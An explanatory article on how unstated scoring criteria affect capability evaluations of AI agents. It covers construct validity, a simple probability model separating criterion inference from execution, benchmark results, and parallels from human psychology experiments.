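# Unstated objectives in capability evaluations: what is measured when an agent is not told how it will be scored

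## What is an unstated objective in a capability evaluation?

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers run these tests while building a model and publish results when they release it, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model could give real help with something dangerous. Many newer tests evaluate agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. An unstated objective, or unstated criterion, is a requirement that affects an agent's score but does not appear in its instructions. When an agent loses points on one, the score alone does not show whether the agent could not do the work or did not know it was required.

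### A bug fix in four parts

Suppose a tester tells an agent that a program's export function drops the last row of every table, and asks for a fix. This request is the agent's instructions. The prompts, tools and control loop that turn a language model into an agent are called the scaffold. Here it consists of a command line, a file editor and a limit of fifty steps. The environment is everything the agent can inspect or change, which in this example is a copy of the program's code, its existing tests, a changelog and a page of guidelines for contributors. The grader is whatever tests, rubric, person or model turns the agent's work into a score. Automatic tests of the export function account for 70 points, and a second language model uses a rubric to award up to 30 more for documentation, which means adding a line to the changelog and correcting the function's description.

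The agent finds the fault, restores the missing row and stops. It scores 70. The tester repeats the run with one added sentence about documenting the change, and the score rises to 100. The first run is in the undisclosed condition, where the scoring criteria are withheld, and the second is in the disclosed condition, where the task is the same but the criteria are supplied. The agent loses points in the first run because it fails at criterion inference (working out what will be scored), not at execution (meeting a criterion once it is aiming at it). If the second run had also scored 70, the tester would have had some reason to doubt that the agent could write documentation.

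Such a grader is common. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, says that coding agents are typically graded with both unit tests, which are short programs that check a piece of code, and a rubric that a model uses to grade overall quality. The guide also recommends running each task several times, since a model's output varies from run to run. Comparing one run in which the agent is told how it will be scored with one in which it isn't would therefore be weak evidence. The guide adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

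### Capability and propensity

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Competence is having the capability, and performance is showing it. If an agent never tried to write documentation, its score is poor evidence of how well it would have done if it had. Evaluators aim to get the system to try through elicitation, which covers any prompting, tools, training or extra computation that brings out what a model can do. Telling the agent what the grader counts is about the easiest form of elicitation.

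A propensity is what a system tends to do by default, as distinct from what it is able to do, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws much the same contrast. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add the formal difference that more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task. In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so a system that is too cautious or too willing to take risks will choose badly even if it can do the arithmetic. Another example is a system that can assign staff to tasks very well but skews its assignments by age or gender.

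The 30 points the agent lost on the bug fix with undisclosed scoring reflect a propensity not to document its work when left to itself. An employer may want to know about that propensity, but it is an error to report it as a limit on what the agent can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI requires providers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities.

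### Constructs and validity

Psychologists faced the underlying problem long before anyone tested software agents. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what qualities of a test researchers should investigate before publishing it. Its chief innovation was the term construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is the ability or trait that a test is supposed to measure, which they described as "some postulated attribute of people". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

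Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety is interpreting the scores, and must address other interpretations, such as that the test measures academic aspiration. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but have almost no relation to social class or vocational aim. Together these findings support the anxiety interpretation and weaken the aspiration one, though no single correlation would settle the question.

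*Validity* (Messick, 1989), a chapter in a handbook of educational measurement, brought the older types of validity together under construct validity. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) described two main ways an interpretation can go wrong.

Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. If the bug-fix grader exports only one ten-row table, a patch that works only for ten rows will pass. That would be a false acceptance, in which the grader passes work that does not meet the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with such heavy reading demands that poor readers score below what they know. Irrelevant factors can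 also inflate scores, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test.

Whether an unstated criterion counts as construct-irrelevant variance depends on what the score is meant to measure. Messick warns that the label is contentious. His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, the 30 points for documentation are contamination if the tester reports a score for debugging, but they belong in the grader if the score is for maintaining software to a professional standard, because leaving them out would underrepresent that construct.

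In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply this reasoning to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. They write the step from score to conclusion as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A, which somebody has to state and defend. Their examples are image recognition and predicting life outcomes, but the scheme also fits the bug fix. To conclude from a score of 70 points that the agent is mediocre at maintaining software, the tester must assume either that the agent was aiming at everything the grader counted or that finding out what to aim at is part of the skill.

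### The 2025 review of language-model benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how often benchmark designers defend assumptions of this sort. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, then recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure and what tasks and scoring it used.

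Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In their scoring, 81.3% used exact matching, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the expected one, and 21.1% required at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON.

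A model can know the answer and still be marked wrong for its format. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that designers test formatting skill separately and allow retries. A benchmark can state its format in the prompt, so the 21.1% figure does not estimate how often criteria go unstated. Their finding that 61.2% of the benchmarks treated the phenomenon they tested as a composite is more relevant. For example, "agentic capabilities" includes both recognising the user's intent and producing structured output. They advise measuring such components separately. A total score alone cannot show whether a model misread the intent or structured its output incorrectly.

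The percentages are approximate. Only 46 articles were coded by two reviewers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Sampling from conferences also leaves out tests that industry laboratories release without peer review.

### Four kinds of unstated criterion

Unstated criteria differ in what an agent could have done to meet them, and small changes to the documentation rubric can produce each kind.

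**Arbitrary details.** Suppose the rubric gives credit only if the agent describes its fix in a file called NOTES-7.txt, and nothing in the instructions or the code mentions such a file. Skill would not help the agent meet this requirement. Anthropic reports a real case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests assumed a particular location, so an agent could write the script and still fail. This is a false rejection, in which the grader fails work that meets the construct, and the resulting zero does not measure ability. Anthropic's engineers say that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the task itself is most often broken. Audits of coding benchmarks have tried to count such cases. The engineers recommend that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. Taken strictly,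 that rule would also forbid the other three kinds of unstated objective, and several groups of test designers plainly do not accept it.

**Requirements discoverable in the environment.** Now the contributors' page says that every fix needs a line in the changelog. An agent that misses this either did not read the page or did not apply it to its task, and both are shortcomings in a software agent. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, holds agents to such requirements. It counts both what the prompt states and what follows from the prompt together with the documented behaviour of the code.

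The low score still needs careful interpretation. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one earbud each, to hear a podcast. Full marks require mono sound and a centred balance, both of which the agent can find in the settings and easily change. The researchers examined 156 partly successful runs, concentrating on cases where the agent could have discovered the necessary information. One recurrent pattern was that agents acted without exploring first.

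The line between an unstated objective and an arbitrary detail is blurred. In one task that Yao and colleagues examined, the user can enter a format name, a colon and a file path, but the prompt doesn't make clear what should happen when the path itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles that case, but many agents' solutions don't. The auditors classed this as a defect in the prompt and didn't count it against the agents.

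**Conventions a competent worker would assume.** Without the contributors' page, updating the changelog would be a matter of professional habit. Other such habits can matter much more. A person who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space does not expect to lose the only copy of anything, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter fail an agent that deletes before checking the backups. Such a criterion is still discoverable, meaning that a competent agent could work it out from the environment or from common practice. But a failure now has more possible causes, because the agent may not know the convention, doubt that it applies, or know it and skip it.

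An unstated objective may also rest on a convention that not everyone shares. Two independent reviewers checked each phone scenario for expectations peculiar to its author, but the researchers concede that the remaining expectations may not hold across cultures and age groups. They also kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The best pass rate among the 16 models they tested in early 2026 was 48.3%, but because they chose the scenarios to be hard, this result doesn't measure how often agents miss such expectations in daily use.

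Some evaluations withhold the goal on purpose to test whether the agent can find it. In ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), agents play unfamiliar turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, and the designers never tell them the objective. An easy first level lets players pick up each game's basic pattern. The foundation lists goal-setting as one of four things it means to measure, along with exploration, modelling how the game works, and planning and execution. Instructions would probably raise the scores, but they would also remove part of what the test is meant to measure. Failing to infer the goal is therefore a legitimate reason for a low score here, though it would not be in a bug-fixing task. However, an agent that never discovers how to win can get the same score as one that discovers it and then plans badly.

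## What does a score measure when part of the criterion is hidden?

The simple arithmetic model below, devised for this reference with invented numbers, illustrates how much it can matter whether an agent failed to recognize the goal or recognized it but fell short. A benchmark published in October 2026 has much the same structure, which allows a rough check of the model.

### A model with three probabilities

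For each unstated criterion, let q be the chance that the agent identifies the criterion and pursues it. Let a be its chance of success when it does pursue the criterion, and b the chance that it meets the criterion by accident while doing something else. The chance of passing that criterion is then

p = qa + (1 − q)b

If the tester discloses the criterion and the agent takes it into account, q becomes 1 and p becomes a. An all-or-nothing grader gives credit only for work that meets every criterion. If the criteria are independent, the chance of full credit is the product of the chances of meeting each one.

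An agent that notices a rule about changelogs but ignores it also has a low q, so q depends on willingness to follow the rule as well as ability to infer the criterion.

Suppose two agents attempt a task with three unstated criteria, and b is 0.1 for each agent. Agent A does the work very well but often fails to infer what is wanted (a = 0.95, q = 0.70). Agent B does the work less well but nearly always infers what is wanted (a = 0.75, q = 0.95). Agent A's chance of passing one unstated criterion is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.695, and its chance of passing all three is 0.695 cubed, or about 0.34.

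| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion, undisclosed | 69.5% | 71.8% |
| All three, undisclosed | 33.6% | 36.9% |
| One criterion, disclosed | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| All three, disclosed | 85.7% | 42.2% |

Agent B is slightly ahead when the criteria are undisclosed, but agent A leads by two to one when they are disclosed. An employer who never writes requirements down would do a little better with agent B. But anyone who used the undisclosed result to judge which agent could do the work on request would pick the wrong one.

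### Why one score cannot identify q and a

Suppose a tester knows only that agent A's pass rate without disclosure is 69.5% per criterion and that b is 0.1. The formula then gives q(a − b) = 0.595. The true pair (q = 0.70, a = 0.95) satisfies this equation, but so do many others, including q = 0.85 with a = 0.80, and q = 1 with a = 0.695. All of them predict the same 33.6% on the three-criterion task. Disclosure would raise that score to 85.7% with the true pair, to 51.2% with q = 0.85, and not at all with q = 1. Running more tasks without disclosure would give a more precise estimate of the 69.5% but wouldn't help identify the true pair. In practice b is also unknown, so even more combinations of values fit the result.

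The score still limits the possible values of a and q. As long as pursuing a criterion makes success more likely, p cannot be higher than a, so the pass rate under an undisclosed criterion is a lower bound on the agent's ability to execute (assuming the grader does not pass bad work). Here a must lie between 0.695 and 1, and q must be at least 0.66. These limits can help a tester show that an agent can do something, but they are of little use for showing that it can't.

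Memory researchers have dealt with the same problem. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* (Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people study a list that includes related pairs of words, such as knife and fork, and then recall what they can. To recall a pair together, a person must have stored it as a unit and then retrieved that unit. The chance of this is the probability of storage multiplied by the probability of retrieval, and researchers cannot work out the two probabilities from their product alone.

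The researchers avoid this problem by counting more kinds of outcome. They record how often people recall both words together, both words apart, only one word, or neither. In the model, a person who stored the pair as a unit but failed to retrieve it recalls neither word, whereas a person who never stored it as a unit may still recall one of them. Four categories give three independent frequencies, which are enough to estimate the probabilities of storage and retrieval, and a third probability for words outside a stored pair. *Multinomial tree models for assessing the status of the reference* gives the usual formula for the degrees of freedom in such models, which is the number of independent data categories minus the number of parameters estimated. A pass-or-fail mark on an undisclosed criterion has one independent category and at least two parameters, so its degrees of freedom are negative.

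### How strict scoring magnifies the loss

On a single criterion, agent A's undisclosed pass rate is 73% of its disclosed rate. With all-or-nothing scoring, the proportion falls to 39% for three criteria and 21% for five (16.2% undisclosed against 77.4% disclosed). It falls because the scoring compounds the same shortfall across criteria, although the agent does no worse on any one of them.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark that lets us see this in real agents. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements, which the researchers fixed before any agent ran, and an agent succeeds only if its work meets all five. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the timed-out payments had usually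 gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

The researchers ran every task with a complete specification and again with a partial instruction from a simulated user who knows only some of the task's five requirements. The partial instruction covers none of the requirements in 39% of tasks and never more than two, but an agent can discover all five from the code, the records or experiments. The table gives first-submission results for four of the twelve models. The last column shows the share of tasks in which a model would have met all five requirements without disclosure if they were independent. This is the model's average pass rate per requirement, raised to the fifth power.

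| Model | Requirements met, disclosed | Requirements met, undisclosed | All five met, disclosed | All five met, undisclosed | All five, undisclosed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 92.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 94.4% | 55.3% | 82.8% | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.4% | 66.3% | 81.3% | 25.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.8% | 48.8% | 64.1% | 10.9% | 2.8% |

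When part of the specification is hidden, Kimi-K3's share of requirements met falls by 23 points and its share of tasks completed falls by 53 points. The all-or-nothing measure, tasks completed, falls more than requirements met for all eight models that completed most tasks with the full specification.

The order of the models also depends on whether they are given the specification. MiMo-v2.6-Flash meets 2.2 points more of the requirements than Kimi-K3 when both have it, and 13.5 points fewer when neither does. When Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times for two other models, the scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.7 points. The 2.2-point lead could therefore be noise, but the 13.5-point deficit is much too large to be. This is milder than the firm reversal in the invented example, since the two models are about equal with the specification and far apart without it.

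The real data also suggest that b = 0.1 is too low for tasks like these. In a third condition, the researchers told agents to do only what the user explicitly requested and infer nothing. The same eight models still met between 26% and 50% of the requirements, although the partial instruction covers only about 14% on average. Some of the difference may come from models that inferred requirements despite being told not to. The rest is accidental success, which reduces how much an agent's score falls when it misses a criterion.

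The comparison gives almost no information about q for the weakest models. Gemma-4-31B-it, for example, met 9.7% of requirements even with the full specification. If a is no higher than b, an agent gets the same score whether or not it worked out what to aim at.

### What changes if criteria are correlated

In every row of the table, the share of tasks with all five requirements met is higher than it would be if passes were independent, so passes tend to occur together. One possible reason is that a single action, such as opening the right log, reveals several requirements at once. But some tasks are also easier than others, which produces the same pattern, and averages over all tasks cannot separate these explanations.

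Correlation between the criteria can undo the ranking reversal. Suppose agents A and B could learn all three criteria from one contributors' page, which each agent either reads and follows or does not. The chance of passing everything is qa³ + (1 − q)b³, which comes to 60.0% for agent A and 40.1% for agent B, so agent A is ahead even without disclosure. Yet each agent's pass rate on any single criterion is unchanged, at 69.5% for agent A and 71.8% for agent B. The same runs would therefore rank agent B first by the average number of criteria passed and agent A first by tasks fully completed.

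### What changes if disclosure gives away the method

So far we have assumed that disclosure affects only q. In practice, a sentence that states a criterion may also explain how to meet it. In one TiGanEval task, the simulated user complains that a response ended without returning its network connection to the shared pool. The full specification for the same requirement requires a response to be closed exactly once, whether it finishes, fails or is abandoned partway, and adds rules about reading it again. An agent given the specification knows both the goal and the cases its code must handle.

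Suppose this kind of specification raises agent B's success rate per criterion from 75% to 95%. Its disclosed score is now 85.7%, the same as agent A's. A tester who attributed the whole gain to better knowledge of the goal would estimate q at 0.73 instead of its true value of 0.95, and would mistake an execution problem for a lack of information. The tester could also make the opposite error, blaming poor execution when the agent had overlooked a line in a long specification.

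The boundary between q and a depends on how precisely the tester words the criterion. After a failed submission in TiGanEval, the simulated user describes one visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent tries again. The eight stronger models fixed 45% of the requirements reported this way at the next submission and 15% at the one after, and left 40% unfixed in both. When the same models had the full specification, they met 84% of the unfixed requirements. Liu and colleagues regard turning a symptom into a rule as part of inferring the requirement. One could also argue that these are failures of execution, because the agent had been told what was wrong and did not fix it.

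The researchers' audit of 100 failed runs raises the same difficulty. They attribute 72 of the failures to mishandled evidence about the requirements. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but did not fix it afterwards. The agent may have failed to recognise the requirement, not cared about it, or not known how to meet it.

### Could latent-capability models separate inference from execution?

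Researchers have several statistical methods for inferring latent capabilities, meaning abilities that nobody observes directly, from large tables of benchmark scores. The simplest gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

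where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b (unrelated to the b above), α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses this approach.

If an undisclosed criterion lowers every model's score by about the same amount, this formula will give the benchmark a higher difficulty estimate. If it lowers some models' scores more than others, the difference will affect either the capability estimates or the gaps between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found such a gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. They took this as weak evidence that the developers had specialised in different things. A model that was better at guessing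 what the tests required would also do better than predicted. The researchers acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used multiple-choice exam, similarly notes that a statistical model with one latent ability cannot show whether that ability combines separate constructs.

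Factor analysis can model scores as the result of several abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic version as x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores, f its few latent capabilities, L the weight of each capability in each score, and e the error specific to each benchmark. The effect of an odd formatting rule in one benchmark can go into e without distorting the capability estimates. But an unstated expectation that recurs across many benchmarks makes their scores rise and fall together, as a real capability would, so its effect can't be separated out this way.

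Abilities that improve together are also hard to separate. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. That factor closely tracked release date. If newer models are better both at working out what is wanted and at doing it, this one factor will include much of both improvements. Zhu did find that several factors usually predicted a held-out benchmark better than one, so the scores have more structure than a single index captures. However, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether any of that structure reflects criterion inference.

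Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, supply the labels in advance by listing the skills each question requires. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to profile 3,811 models on 100 skills. When the researchers retrained their system from different starting points, its skill estimates correlated at 0.96 between runs. For a rival method without named skills, the correlations were near zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated the results into the best possible alignment. Naming the skills clearly helps, but SkillEval gets its skills by having a language model read the question, so it would miss any requirement that exists only in the grader.

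DINA is the diagnosis model closest to the q, a and b model. In DINA, a test-taker with all the skills a question needs has one probability of answering correctly (corresponding to a), and a test-taker who lacks any of them has a lower one (corresponding to b). *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) applies DINA to the answers of 2,765 models to 903 difficult mathematics problems. A tester could in principle add "works out what will be scored" to the list of skills.

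That would work only with the right mix of questions. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly what mix DINA needs. At least three questions must require each skill, and at least one of those must require no other skill. After one single-skill question for each skill is set aside, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining questions. A benchmark made up entirely of undisclosed tasks doesn't meet these conditions, because every task requires both inference and execution.

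Adding one task that needs only the first skill and one that needs only the second would not be enough either. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-question test with two single-skill questions and eight that needed both skills. Even with 100,000 simulated test-takers, two different sets of parameter values fitted the answers exactly as well as each other. Formal models could therefore separate inference from execution, but only if the tester varies what the agent is told, and a table with one score per model per benchmark contains no such variation. *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* describes a related model for tests in which the required components differ from item to item, as they would in a benchmark that mixed disclosed and undisclosed tasks.

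### When q belongs to the construct

Whether q is part of the construct depends on the claim, as with the documentation points in the bug fix. If the claim is that an agent can do a piece of work when asked, differences in q are construct-irrelevant variance, and the relevant figure for agent A is 85.7%. Safety teams usually test this claim when they assess whether a model could help with something dangerous, since a person who wants that help can spell out what they need.

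If the claim is that users will get acceptable work from a short request, q belongs in the score, and 33.6% is the better figure. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter define the ability they test as identifying, reasoning about and satisfying requirements that users expect but never state. In one of their examples, a user asks to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. Because the definition includes satisfying the requirement, poor execution can also cause a low score on their test. Someone who wanted to measure only criterion inference would have to treat differences in a as the contamination.

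If a score is meant to show how an agent performs in ordinary use, that also limits which criteria a tester can fairly leave out. For TiGanEval, Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred about 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The rest resemble the arbitrary file name in the bug-fix example, and missing them on a first attempt should not count against an agent, whatever the score is meant to show.

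## How do instructions change what a test of human ability measures?

Long before there were software agents to test, psychologists withheld scoring criteria from test-takers and then supplied them. Their experiments show how much ability a score can miss when test-takers have no reason to display it. Some also examine whether changing the instructions only raises or lowers scores or also changes which abilities the scores reflect, a question that the arithmetic of q and a leaves open.

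### Latent learning in rats

The best-known early case used rats, which received no instructions. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (Tolman and Honzik, 1930), hungry rats ran a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onward. By day 12, the third group was doing as well as the group that had always found food, according to the caption to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

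If the rats had needed food to learn, the late-rewarded group should have started day 11 about where the regularly fed group started day 1, and improved just as gradually. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use that knowledge until there was food to run to. Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats that never found food showed no such jump, so ten days of practice alone cannot explain it.

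A tester who stopped on day 10 would have recorded the rats' behavior accurately but underestimated what they knew. More unrewarded trials would not have helped much, for the same reason that more undisclosed runs do not separate q from a. Food differs slightly from disclosing a criterion because it gave the rats a reason to take the short route, whereas a sentence about the changelog mainly tells an agent what the tester wants. Both raise q, because q covers willingness as well as knowledge.

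### Recall without a warning

Hyde and Jenkins (1969) found that people can do very well on a test they don't know is coming. In *Differential Effects of Incidental Tasks on the Organization of Recall*, they read people a list of 24 words. One group rated how pleasant each word was, another estimated how many letters it had, and another checked it for the letter e. Within each task, only some people knew they would have to recall the words.

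People who rated words for pleasantness, without being warned of a recall test, recalled about 16 words, the same as people who were asked only to memorise the list. People who attended to letters without a warning recalled nine or ten. Those who did the letter task with a warning recalled only slightly more, still well short of 16.

In the terms of the earlier model, rating pleasantness made b nearly equal to a. People met the recall criterion while aiming at something else, because thinking about a word's meaning is a good way to remember it. The letter-checkers who were warned knew the criterion but could do little to meet it, because their assigned task kept drawing their attention elsewhere. Disclosure made little difference in either case, but for opposite reasons. A small gap between disclosed and undisclosed scores therefore does not prove that the test-taker had inferred the criterion.

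The pleasantness group probably didn't recall more words just because its members were more interested or tried harder. In Till and Jenkins's *The effects of cued orienting tasks on the free recall of words*, each person did both tasks within one list, with a cue after each word indicating which task to do. The same people recalled more of the words they had rated for pleasantness than of the words they had checked for letters.

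The finding also depends on when the test takes place. McDaniel and Masson, in *Long-term retention*, ran a similar experiment with 96 undergraduates and tested some of them 24 hours later. A warning about the test made no difference to immediate recall if people had been thinking about the words' meaning. In the delayed test, people who had deliberately tried to learn the words remembered more. A tester who measured only immediate recall would have missed this effect of the unstated objective.

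### What "be creative" does to a creativity test

In divergent-thinking tests, people give many answers to an open question, such as how a knife can be used. Scorers may count the ideas (fluency), count the categories they fall into (flexibility), or judge how unusual they are (originality). The standard instruction is only to give as many ideas as possible. Kleinkorres, Forthmann and Holling (2021), in *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, report a long-standing complaint that this leaves people unsure whether to be productive or creative. If scorers then credit originality, they are using an unstated criterion, and adding "be creative" to the instruction discloses it.

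Telling people to be creative has a fairly large effect on how original their answers are and little effect on how many they give. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 165 comparisons from 38 studies and found that these instructions raised originality by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. The effect on fluency, the number of answers given, was close to zero (0.02), and the estimate for flexibility was too uncertain to show a change in either direction. Averaged over every kind of score, the gain was 0.26 standard deviations.

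The figure for originality is probably less reliable than it looks. Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated 25 of the 38 studies as methodologically weak, and a statistical test suggested that publication bias may have distorted the originality result. Two of the most extreme values came from a single 1986 study. The effect was still at least 0.70 when the outliers were removed one at a time, so there is little doubt that it is positive. The researchers also found that longer time limits raised originality by about as much as the instruction did (0.89). Unoriginal answers under the standard conditions could therefore reflect a shortage of time as easily as a misunderstanding of what scorers wanted.

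It is harder to establish whether disclosure changes what the scores correlate with. In *Ready, set, create* (2014), Nusbaum, Silvia and Beaty measured people's fluid intelligence (roughly, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) and gave them two divergent-thinking tasks. They told people to be creative in one task and to produce as many ideas as possible in the other. The instruction to be creative led to fewer but better ideas. Fluid intelligence predicted how creative people's ideas were under that instruction more strongly than it predicted how many ideas they had under the other.

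That comparison changes both the instruction and the scoring, so the difference could come from either. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, separated the two using 849 correlations from 112 studies. The overall correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.25. The instruction considered alone had no detectable effect on it, but the combination of instruction and scoring did. The correlation was highest when people were told to be creative and scorers judged originality, and clearly lower when people were given the same instruction but scorers only counted ideas.

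The most relevant comparison for evaluating agents keeps the scoring fixed on originality and changes only what people are told. Gerwig and colleagues found a higher correlation with the creative instruction, but the difference was not significant in their main analysis and approached or reached significance only in further checks. Only 14 of their studies used that instruction, while 59 asked for many ideas. The evidence leans towards a real change but does not settle the question.

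A calculation with invented numbers suggests why such a change could be small, or even go the other way. Suppose that everyone's originality score has a base component, with a standard deviation of 1, that correlates at 0.30 with intelligence, and that aiming at originality adds one point. Under a clear instruction everyone gets the extra point, and the correlation stays at 0.30. Under a vague instruction only half the people get it, so the average score is half a point lower. If intelligence is unrelated to who gets the point, the variance rises from 1 to 1.25, and the correlation falls only slightly, to 0.30/√1.25, or about 0.27.

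Now suppose that more intelligent people are more likely to guess that originality counts, so that intelligence and aiming for originality correlate at 0.30. Intelligence and the score then correlate at about 0.39 under the vague instruction, higher than under the clear one, because guessing the hidden criterion also draws on intelligence. A vague instruction can therefore weaken or strengthen a test's link with general ability, depending on who tends to guess the criterion.

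Advocates of the creative instruction usually argue instead that intelligence matters more under it because searching for unusual ideas takes more deliberate control of attention than listing whatever comes to mind. Kleinkorres and colleagues tested this on 51 people by adding a distraction to some of the tasks. Participants had to watch a series of digits and press a key at every third odd digit in a row. If creative instructions demanded more control, the distraction should have harmed creativity most under those instructions. It did not, although the creative instruction again produced fewer and more creative ideas.

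Whether a stronger correlation with intelligence is a better result depends on how one views creativity. Wallach and Kogan, who designed a widely used battery of creativity tests in the 1960s, recommended a playful setting with no time limit, partly so that test anxiety would not inflate the link between creativity and intelligence. In the studies that Gerwig and colleagues collected, the correlation in such game-like settings was too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who sees creativity as separate from intelligence may prefer that result, while someone who thinks creative work requires reasoning may suspect that people don't show their best when they believe they are playing a game.

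### Typical and maximum performance

Cronbach, who helped define construct validity, also distinguished tests that ask for a person's best from tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". This is close to the distinction between capability and propensity. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) extended it from tests to work. According to *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008), workers show maximum performance when they know they are being evaluated, have been told to make a great effort, and need to keep it up only briefly. Typical performance is what they do over a long period when they are unaware of any evaluation and nobody has asked for their best. Most situations fall somewhere between the two.

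Sackett and his co-authors compared the speed of supermarket cashiers on ordinary days, which the checkout equipment recorded, with their speed when they knew they were being timed and had been asked to do their best. The two speeds correlated at only about 0.3 among experienced cashiers, and less among new ones. Beus and Whitman (2012) later combined the available studies in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* and estimated the correlation at 0.42. The square of that is 0.18, so variation in people's best performance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in their ordinary performance. Beus and Whitman also found that ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance.

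This is better evidence than the creativity studies that instructions and setting can change what a score reflects, and some of it comes from experiments designed to test that. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson had people look up the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half, with the quick-search functions blocked to make the work tedious. Of the 150 volunteers, eight left early, saying the task was too strenuous or too boring, and four more were lost to technical problems. Among the remaining 138, motivation rose when the conditions called for maximum performance. Under those conditions, differences in how hard people tried predicted their results less well, and differences in knowledge and skill predicted them better.

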